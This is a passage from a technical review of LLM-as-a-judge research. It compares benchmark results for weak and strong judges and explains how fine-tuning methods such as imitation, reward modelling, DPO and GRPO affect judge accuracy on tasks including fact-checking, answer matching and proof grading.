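In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges could tell right answers from wrong ones when the same strong model wrote both. They had GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both, judges could not rely on differences in style. The final set had 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

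Judges were given each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the better answer both times. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero, and one that chose at random each time would average 25%. A judge that chose at random the first time and stuck with the same answer after the swap would average 50%.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3%. Models trained to reason at length did considerably better, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 80.9% in early 2025.

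To find out whether judging was easier than solving, Tan and colleagues had four models answer the same questions themselves.

| Model | Mathematics: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging | All questions: solving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 54.6% / 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 57.7% / 56.9% |
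| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 40.3% / 47.1% |

Overall, judging was about as hard as solving, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was somewhat better at judging. All four models were better judges than solvers in mathematics, but this may not mean much. A judge has only two answers to choose from, so it can solve what it can and guess the rest. If GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and guessed on the others, it would score between 69% and 80%, depending on how often its guesses survived the swap. Its actual score of 75% is within that range. (This assumes that its own wrong answers rarely match the wrong answer in the pair.)

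In coding, all four models were much worse at judging than at solving. Code with tests is a standard example of something easy to check because it can be run, but these judges couldn't run the programs and had to work out what they would do by reading them.

Most of the fine-tuned judges did badly. PandaLM scored 13.1%, the three JudgeLM models between 25% and 36%, and the three versions of Prometheus 2 between 35% and 40%. Scores this low probably include many verdicts that changed when the order of the answers changed. Two newer judges from the company Skywork did better. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for the Llama model it was based on, and the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 57.4%, compared with 52.3% for its base model.

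Reward models trained on preference data scored between 59% and 64%. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 62.3% and judged GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that a specialised judge built from a weak model can judge a stronger one.

The comparison favors the small reward model in two ways. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order cannot change which one it prefers, and it would score 50% by guessing rather than 25%. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50% on coding. The test was also unusually hard for GPT-4o, since Tan and colleagues chose questions on which it was inconsistent. When they built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The small reward model learned something useful, but it still chose the wrong answer in more than a third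 of the pairs.

Models from 2026 do far better on the same benchmark. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores each for Kimi K3 (93.5% and 80.5%) and Qwen 3.6-27B (90.9% and 87.0%). These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 154, so they probably cover only the knowledge questions, on which o3-mini scored 67.5%. But the answers in JudgeBench still come from GPT-4o, now an old model. The higher scores therefore show how judges perform when they are stronger than the model they grade, and are little evidence of whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one.

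### Questions the judge cannot answer

An average can hide how a weak judge does on the cases that matter most, the questions it can't answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated these from the questions the judge could answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, 40 from MT-Bench and 160 about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees graded every answer and counted any answer with a mistake as wrong.

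The table shows how closely the judge agreed with the analysts, as measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, its own answer as reference | Questions it could not answer, human reference |
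|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If right answers came first about half the time, a kappa of 0.30 means that GPT-4o chose correctly in roughly 65% of the pairs from questions it could not answer. So most of these judges had a slight ability to recognize right answers they could not have produced. This advantage nearly disappeared when they graded one answer at a time. Without a reference, their agreement on questions they could not answer was between 0.03 and 0.18. Seeing a right answer beside a wrong one seems to help, and a judge scoring a single answer from a stronger model lacks that comparison.

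With a correct human-written answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's agreement on these questions rose to 0.83, slightly higher than its agreement without a reference on questions it could answer. The questions were therefore probably not just harder to grade. The judges could compare answers well but lacked a correct one to compare with, and writing their own did not help because it was wrong.

Reference answers can be wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were incorrect or inconsistent. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, because it led judges to reject correct answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges may disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

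Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weaker judge will become less reliable as the capability gap grows. Their reasoning is sound for judges like the ones they tested, because as the evaluated model improves, more of its right answers will be to questions the judge cannot answer, where the judge's verdicts are least reliable. But none of their judges had special training in grading, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning can improve verdicts on such questions.

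### How small judges perform before training

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models as judges, providing a baseline for claims about fine-tuning when the judge has a reference answer. Eight of their ten benchmarks covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, with answers that a program could check. On the other two, judges rated summaries and conversations from 1 to 5. On the checkable questions, each judge that could give a quick verdict gave one within 10 tokens and another with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning.

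| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy with a short verdict | Accuracy with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The judge's size mattered little above about 4 billion parameters. Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of Phi-4, which is more than three times as large. Given reference answers, a small model can reach 88% with only a prompt, so a fine-tuned judge that does the same has not achieved much.

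Whether long reasoning made judges more accurate depended on the subject. Thirteen judges could give either a short verdict or one with long reasoning. On mathematics, 8 of them were more accurate with short verdicts, typically by 2 to 7 percentage points on a dataset. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with long reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% with short verdicts to 94.6% with long reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge can match a number quickly, while commonsense questions take longer to judge.

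All the leading judges did worse on general reasoning than on mathematics when they gave short verdicts. The drop was about 10 points for Phi-4 and the stronger Qwen3 models, but 37 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Laddha and colleagues think Qwen2.5's training may have concentrated on mathematics. The references may also have contributed, because the judges got full worked solutions for the mathematics questions but only the final answer for the others.

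Skill at checking answers carried over poorly to rating conversations. Phi-4, the best judge on the checkable questions, came ninth on MT-Bench, where the ground truth was the scores of two much larger models. Its ranking of the answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with theirs. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with a correlation of 0.57, although it was slightly less accurate than Phi-4 on the checkable questions.

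## What fine-tuning can and cannot add to a judge

Developers use four main methods to train judges, and these differ in how well they supply subject knowledge, reasoning ability and a grading standard. The bookshop problem can illustrate all four as a training example with two answers, $280 and $295, and a label marking $280 as better.

### Imitating written judgments

In the simplest method, a person or a stronger model writes out a judgment of the pair. It gives the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, adds them up to $280, and picks the first answer. Training then makes the judge more likely to produce that text, one token at a time, by minimising

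loss = −Σ log P(token | the problem, both answers, the earlier tokens of the judgment)

The sum covers every token, so each subtotal counts as much as the final verdict. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), this is the most common way to train a judge.

Besides the grading standard, the teacher's example can give the judge facts and methods it lacks. But on the next problem the judge has to work out the subtotals itself, and it may have learned only what such a calculation looks like. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *RM-R1* that models trained this way often overfit to patterns in the examples.

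Even so, the written reasoning helps. The same researchers trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 9,000 examples. The version trained to give only the verdict averaged 76.6% on three benchmarks for judges, while the version also trained on explanations written by stronger models averaged 79.2%.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found signs that imitation helps less on questions that take more reasoning to judge. Across five categories of question, a model's improvement tended to be smaller where more of the questions required reasoning. Five categories are too few to establish a trend, and the share of questions requiring reasoning explained only about half the variation in improvement.

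### Learning a score from pairs

A conventional reward model writes nothing. The developer replaces the part of a language model that produces words with one that produces a single number, then runs each answer through it separately. Call the scores s₁ for $280 and s₂ for $295. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds of winning, gives the probability that the first answer is better as

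P = 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

and training minimises

loss = −log P

If the right answer starts with a score of 0.3 and the wrong answer with 0.8, the model gives the right answer a 38% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the right answer's score and lowers the wrong answer's. At 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves it unchanged, so the scores can rank the answers without showing that either is right.

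This method can teach a grading standard from only a list of winners. It is a poor way to teach facts or reasoning, because the label doesn't identify the mistake that led to $295. The model may pick up any feature that tends to separate winners from losers, including length. It also can't write out the subtotals before scoring, so it must do any checking in a single pass through the network.

### Preferring one judgment to another

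A judge that writes explanations can also learn from its own attempts. It judges the bookshop pair several times, and the developer keeps one judgment that ends with the right verdict and one that ends with the wrong one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(good)/P₀(good)) − log(P(bad)/P₀(bad))])

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, P is the probability the judge now gives to a judgment, P₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β controls how far training moves the judge from its starting point. Training makes the good judgment more likely relative to the bad one.

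This method doesn't require anyone to write example explanations. But if the judge gets the verdict wrong every time, there is no good judgment to prefer. The method selects among arguments the judge can already produce, so it is better suited to making sound reasoning more frequent than to teaching the judge new facts.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps producing new judgments as it changes, and a program rewards those whose verdict matches the label. A common version, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same example:

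advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at the bookshop pair and picks the correct answer, $280, in two of them. A correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The two correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six have an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.

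If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a blind spot in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, because a model most needs to learn the problems it never solves.

A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. If it guesses eight times on the same question, all eight guesses will be wrong only about once in 256 times, so training nearly always has a correct choice to reward. But when the judge cannot assess the question, training rewards whatever argument came before a lucky guess.

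In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule, rewarding the judge only if it picked the better answer with the pair shown in both orders, which makes lucky guesses rarer. On PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, the share of pairs that their 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%.

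J1 also allows a fairly clean comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, started from the same Llama models and used the same training pairs as J1, but was trained with DPO. On PPE Correctness, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 54.7%, EvalPlanner 52.8% and J1 59.2%. At 70 billion parameters, the scores were 65.7%, 70.2% and 72.9%. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO at both sizes, and DPO helped only the larger model.

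### Can training put new facts into a judge?

These methods support the view that training mostly teaches the grading standard and brings out ability the model already has. The labels on J1's 22,000 training pairs carry one bit of information each, less than three kilobytes in total, or about a page of text. That is plenty to teach a standard that applies to every answer, but far too little to teach the facts of anatomy or law. Imitation is the main exception, since a teacher's explanation can carry much more than one bit.

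Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how well a model learns facts through fine-tuning. They sorted factual questions by whether the model could already answer them, then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in its training data. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it eventually learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. They trained the model to answer questions rather than judge answers, but there is little reason to expect a judge to learn facts more easily.

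### Can reinforcement learning extend reasoning?

The corresponding dispute about reasoning is much less settled. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

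With a single attempt, the trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guessing explains little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

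Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to follow lines of reasoning it could already produce, though the model sometimes loses others. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, could extend the range of problems it solves.

Some later work supports them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed what a model wrote but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. If that holds more widely, it is discouraging for judges, whose job is to notice errors. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a three-dollar experiment in which training improved single attempts by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop could come from a single problem in a set of 30, so it adds very little support.

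Other researchers think the averages hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some of them, but it also stopped solving problems it had solved before, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only the problems with the lowest success rates, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

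A model might also build a new ability out of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps a model can already do until it can chain them into solutions it could not reach before. For example, a judge that checks each of a small sudoku's twelve groups correctly 90% of the time will get all twelve right only 28% of the time. At 99% per group, it will get them all right 89% of the time. The judge goes from useless to fairly good without learning any new kind of step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which models learned to combine skills this way, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

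Cai and colleagues got clearer gains by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about teachers and suggests that a model may need only a few demonstrations.

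The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. That seems about right, and it suggests that a small judge could learn to check answers slightly harder than those it can check now. There is much less reason to expect it to learn to check answers far beyond its current ability.

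These studies tested models that solve problems, and pass@k would be a poor test of a judge that picks between two answers. A judge guessing at random would pick the right answer at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. Comparing judges' accuracy before and after training, on questions that need different abilities, gives more useful evidence.

### When the labels are wrong

All four methods treat the label as correct. If GPT-4 had labelled the bookshop pair and repeated its addition mistake, every method would have trained the judge to prefer the wrong answer.

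The effect of labelling errors on a judge depends on whether they are random or consistent. If a labeller gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the right verdict is still the best prediction for every pair, so a judge with enough examples can become more accurate than the labeller. But if the labeller consistently prefers the longer answer when the mathematics gets hard, the judge can learn that preference along with the rest of the standard.

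Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how far a model can surpass its labeller in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They first trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

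PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor)/(student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

A student can do much better than the model that labelled its examples. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's score and that of a copy trained on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scored 60% and the copy 90%, a student that recovered half the gap would score 75%.

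The students recovered much less of the gap in reward modelling, usually only about a tenth. This task, in which the models learned to predict which chatbot reply people preferred, is the closest in the study to judging.

The student in Burns and colleagues' experiment was also larger than its teacher, whereas a small judge is usually the smaller model, and it probably already had much of the ability that the labels didn't convey. Better labels or more robust training may help a small judge avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes, but they cannot draw out ability it doesn't have.

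The judge model JudgeLRM appears to have surpassed its teacher, GPT-4. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's verdicts and tested it on about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with the human labels 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. However, the GPT-4 figure comes from an earlier paper, and it was not very hard to beat on this test, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no training as a judge already scored 68.5%.

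Developers can also label training pairs without verdicts from the teacher or any other judge. For mathematics, Whitehouse and colleagues paired a correct answer with one that did not match the answer key. For everyday requests, they had a model write a distorted version of the request and answer it, then used that answer as the worse one. However, such an answer is wrong mainly because it addresses a slightly different request, so these pairs may teach a judge little about subtle factual errors.

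### What reasoning judges gained

A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Four projects from 2025 trained such judges by reinforcement learning, some after a stage of imitation learning. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth, TIR-Judge, which can also write and run Python code while judging. The table includes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, for comparison.

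| Judge | Parameters | Training data | Score | Larger judge on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 3 and 7 billion | GPT-4's verdicts, from a set of 100,000 examples | 77.7% and 78.3% agreement with human labels | DeepSeek-R1: 78.7% |
| J1 | 8 and 70 billion | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 59.2% and 72.9% on PPE Correctness | DeepSeek-R1: 76.5% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5 versions) | 7, 14 and 32 billion | About 73,000 pairs, with written explanations for 8,700 | 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% on average over three benchmarks | A 70-billion-parameter reward model: 78.8% |
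| TIR-Judge (trained without a teacher) | 4 and 8 billion | 26,000 pairs | 76.3% and 75.7% on PPE Correctness | DeepSeek-R1: 76.5% |

The JudgeLRM paper claims that its judge beats DeepSeek-R1. It does on F1, which combines precision and recall, but not on plain agreement. JudgeLRM's strength also seems narrow. On the three benchmarks used to test RM-R1, it averaged 64.3%, the lowest of any judge with a complete set of scores.

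In two of the projects, training did not make up for size. J1's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 59.2% on PPE Correctness, well below the 65.7% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama without such training. Chen, Li and colleagues found that larger versions of RM-R1 also gained more from training, as one would expect if training mainly brings out existing ability. However, they compared only three sizes, and TIR-Judge showed the opposite result: its 4-billion-parameter version gained more than the 8-billion one and finished slightly ahead.

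The RM-R1 paper also measures what each component of its training contributed. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% before this training. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%. Adding better instructions raised it to 90.8%, and adding an initial stage of imitation raised it to 91.4%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained.

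RM-R1 is prompted to solve a reasoning question itself before choosing the better answer. J1 learned to write its own reference answers during training. Both approaches make sense for questions the judge can solve, but Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's own answer is no help as a reference on questions it can't solve. A judge that solves the problem first gets little benefit from the fact that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

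### Teaching a judge to run code

TIR-Judge avoids part of this problem by using code to check replies. One test request asks for a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B without TIR-Judge's training miscounted the Os in its written reasoning, getting 23 for one reply and 20 for the other, and chose the wrong reply. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code, counted 58 and 60, and detected that the second reply was not all in capitals.

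Without training, access to code barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's score on PPE Correctness, which went from 65.5% to 65.7%. The score rose to 75.7% after training that alternated between reinforcement learning, which gave full reward only for a correct verdict and working code, and imitation of the judge's own successful attempts. A version that first imitated a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 73.0%.

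The improvement varied a great deal with what the questions required.

| Questions from | Mainly tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 58.4% | 80.8% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 80.2% | 94.0% |
| MBPP-Plus | Short programs | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 57.3% | 58.5% |

The gains were large where a program can count or calculate, and small where the judge has to know some science. We would expect this if training improves a judge's procedures much more than its knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter judge fits this pattern less well, because its score on the science questions rose from 35.0% to 61.7%. But 35.0% is well below chance, so the untrained model probably had a more basic fault that training fixed. Xu, Chen and colleagues also trained both models with their built-in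 reasoning mode switched off, and switching it on might have produced some of the same improvement without training.

Results on RewardBench 2, where judges pick the best of several answers, show a similar split. The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge averaged 73.4%, close to the 76.5% of Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025. TIR-Judge scored higher on mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but much lower on factual accuracy (64.8% to 82.7%).

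Chen, Li and colleagues use one case to show RM-R1 at its best, but it illustrates the same weakness. The judge compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease and gave accuracy the greatest weight. It then marked one list down partly for including vision loss, which it treated as untypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and doctors list vision problems among its symptoms. The judge chose a good criterion but lacked the medical knowledge to apply it reliably.

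### More consistent, but not always

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they came from. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had every judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. In the harder version of the test, one model wrote all six answers, so they differed little. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts did not match.

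| Original model | Inconsistent before training | Fine-tuned judge | Inconsistent after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | M-Prometheus-3B | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | JudgeLRM-3B | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | M-Prometheus-7B | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | JudgeLRM-7B | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.5% | Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | Skywork-Critic-8B | 44.0% |

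Five of the six judges became more consistent. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, became less consistent, mostly on questions about factual accuracy, exact instructions and keeping to the point, though it improved slightly on mathematics and safety. Yet on the JudgeLRM paper's test, its agreement with human labels was 9 points higher than its original model's.

Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM's training data contained biases and that the 3-billion-parameter model was too small to learn from the data without picking them up. They did not retrain the judge on cleaner data to test this explanation.

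Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict whichever answer comes first, and may be wrong every time. Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 models that had not been fine-tuned as judges, those that contradicted themselves less also made fewer errors, so consistency is some evidence of accuracy. But they tested the fine-tuned judges only for consistency, and training can make a model more consistent by giving it a simple bias.

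The model a judge is fine-tuned from also matters. Qwen3-4B, a newer model with no special training as a judge, was inconsistent on 38.8% of the same pairs, fewer than any of the six fine-tuned judges. A developer with an old fine-tuned judge might therefore gain more by switching to a newer small model than by training the old one further.

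## Tasks on which small trained judges match larger models

If training improves a judge's procedures and grading standard more than its knowledge, a small trained judge should do best when the prompt contains nearly everything it needs to know. Researchers have built judges for several such tasks, and some match models that cost hundreds of times as much to run. Dorner and colleagues exempted specialised evaluators of this kind from their argument about weaker judges.

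### When the evidence is in the prompt

A chatbot that summarises a document may add claims that the document doesn't support. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes small judges that look for such claims. The judge reads the document and one sentence of the summary, then decides whether the document supports the sentence, which it can do without knowing whether the sentence is true.

The task still takes some reasoning. In one example, a speaker in an interview predicts that airlines will blame delays on weather and labour problems. An expert replies that he understands about the weather but that labour is within the airlines' control. A summary states that airlines blame both and that experts disagree. The expert disagrees only about labour, so the correct verdict is "unsupported".

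Difficult examples like this are scarce, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to make them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then a document that included all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence and rewriting the document usually produced a version that no longer supported the claim. GPT-4 confirmed this by checking the fact against the few remaining sentences, which is easier than checking a whole document, so the training labels could be more accurate than GPT-4's ordinary verdicts.

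The team made 14,000 examples with this method and a related one, added 21,000 from an existing dataset, and trained a model with 770 million parameters on the combined set. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets labelled by people. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Running the test cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. A model of the same type and size, trained on 163,000 examples from the existing dataset alone, scored 61.4%, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

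The judge matched GPT-4 but was still unreliable. On ExpertQA, one of the ten datasets, both models scored about 59%, when guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was 8 points better at checking Wikipedia claims against their citations. The larger models in the comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, so the result doesn't show that a judge this small can match a current large model.

Comparing an answer with a reference answer is easier still. Simple programs can do it when answers are neatly formatted, but they often fail to match "one hundred" with 100, or to find the final answer in pages of reasoning. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 43,204 examples. GPT-4o labelled each example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and any example on which the two labels differed. People also checked every label in the test data.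 One test set was similar to the training data, and another contained seven unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Judge | Accuracy on similar questions | Accuracy on unfamiliar question sets | Accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 97.3% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| xVerify, 14 billion | 97.2% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |

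The 3-billion-parameter judge essentially tied with GPT-4o, while the smallest fell about 3 points behind on unfamiliar mathematics. The unfamiliar sets contained 6,468 answers, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. Training for this task mattered, since the 33-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM, an earlier general-purpose judge, scored only 52% on the first test.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, made their test harder by selecting answers that were difficult to judge. They collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models and discarded those on which three smaller judges agreed. They trained their judge on answers that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, judged consistently under several prompts. People labelled the answers still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test set. Some disputes were about what the question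 asked for. If a question asks for a simplified expression, an equivalent but unsimplified one is wrong, even though a judge that checks only for equality would accept it.

Liu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on reference matching, but they left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. Laddha and colleagues found that small models already did the remaining task fairly well with only a prompt. Reference matching is therefore weak evidence that training can close a capability gap, even though its accuracies are the highest of any task here.

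### Grading proofs without a reference

Proofs are a better test because a correct final answer is not enough, so the judge has to follow the argument. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its score when it also had to give a valid proof.

That result comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which collected 5,062 proofs by six leading models of the time. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked the proofs right or wrong. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which suggests that each was wrong about 5% of the time.

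The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 of these proofs, using reinforcement learning with the human labels. They tested it on 292 proofs of problems not in the training set.

| Judge | Accuracy of a single verdict | Accuracy of a majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| The 8-billion-parameter judge after training | 83.8% | 88.1% |
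| The same model before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1. The small model scored only slightly above 64% before training, and training brought it level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the majority-vote results don't reliably distinguish the trained model from GPT-5 either.

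This judge misjudged 12% of the proofs, while the models that wrote them were wrong 64% of the time. Because it erred less often than they did, it isn't subject to the factor-of-two limit that applies to most weaker judges. If it erred equally often on right and wrong proofs, its sample efficiency factor would be about 2.3, enough to replace more than half the expert labels.

Seeing an official solution didn't improve the trained judge's accuracy, which went from 83.8% to 83.1%. The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiments did benefit from seeing a reference, but a proof already contains the argument that the judge has to check, and a valid proof may look nothing like the official one.

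Having the strongest model grade its own proofs is not obviously better than using a small trained judge. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as judges of their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% of each other model's proofs.

The small judge did much worse on harder mathematics. Its training data came almost entirely from school competitions, and the researchers also tested it on 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its single verdicts were 75.0% accurate, compared with 72.1% before training, a difference within the margin of error. With a majority vote of five verdicts, it scored 77.0%, up from 72.4% before training. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 83.8% with a single verdict.

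Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly 83% of the Putnam problems, so a judge that is 77% accurate makes more errors than Gemini does and can again reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of two. If the judge is equally accurate on Gemini's right and wrong proofs, the factor is only about 1.2. The same trained judge can therefore save more than half the labels on one set of problems and less than a fifth on a harder one.

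Right-or-wrong verdicts also miss much of what a human marker would notice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares judges by having them pick the best of 16 proofs. A simple right-or-wrong judge picked proofs worth an average of 2.48 marks out of 7, while one that gave marks from 0 to 7 picked proofs worth 4.14. Always picking the proof with the highest human mark would have averaged 4.62.

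### Learning where to draw the line

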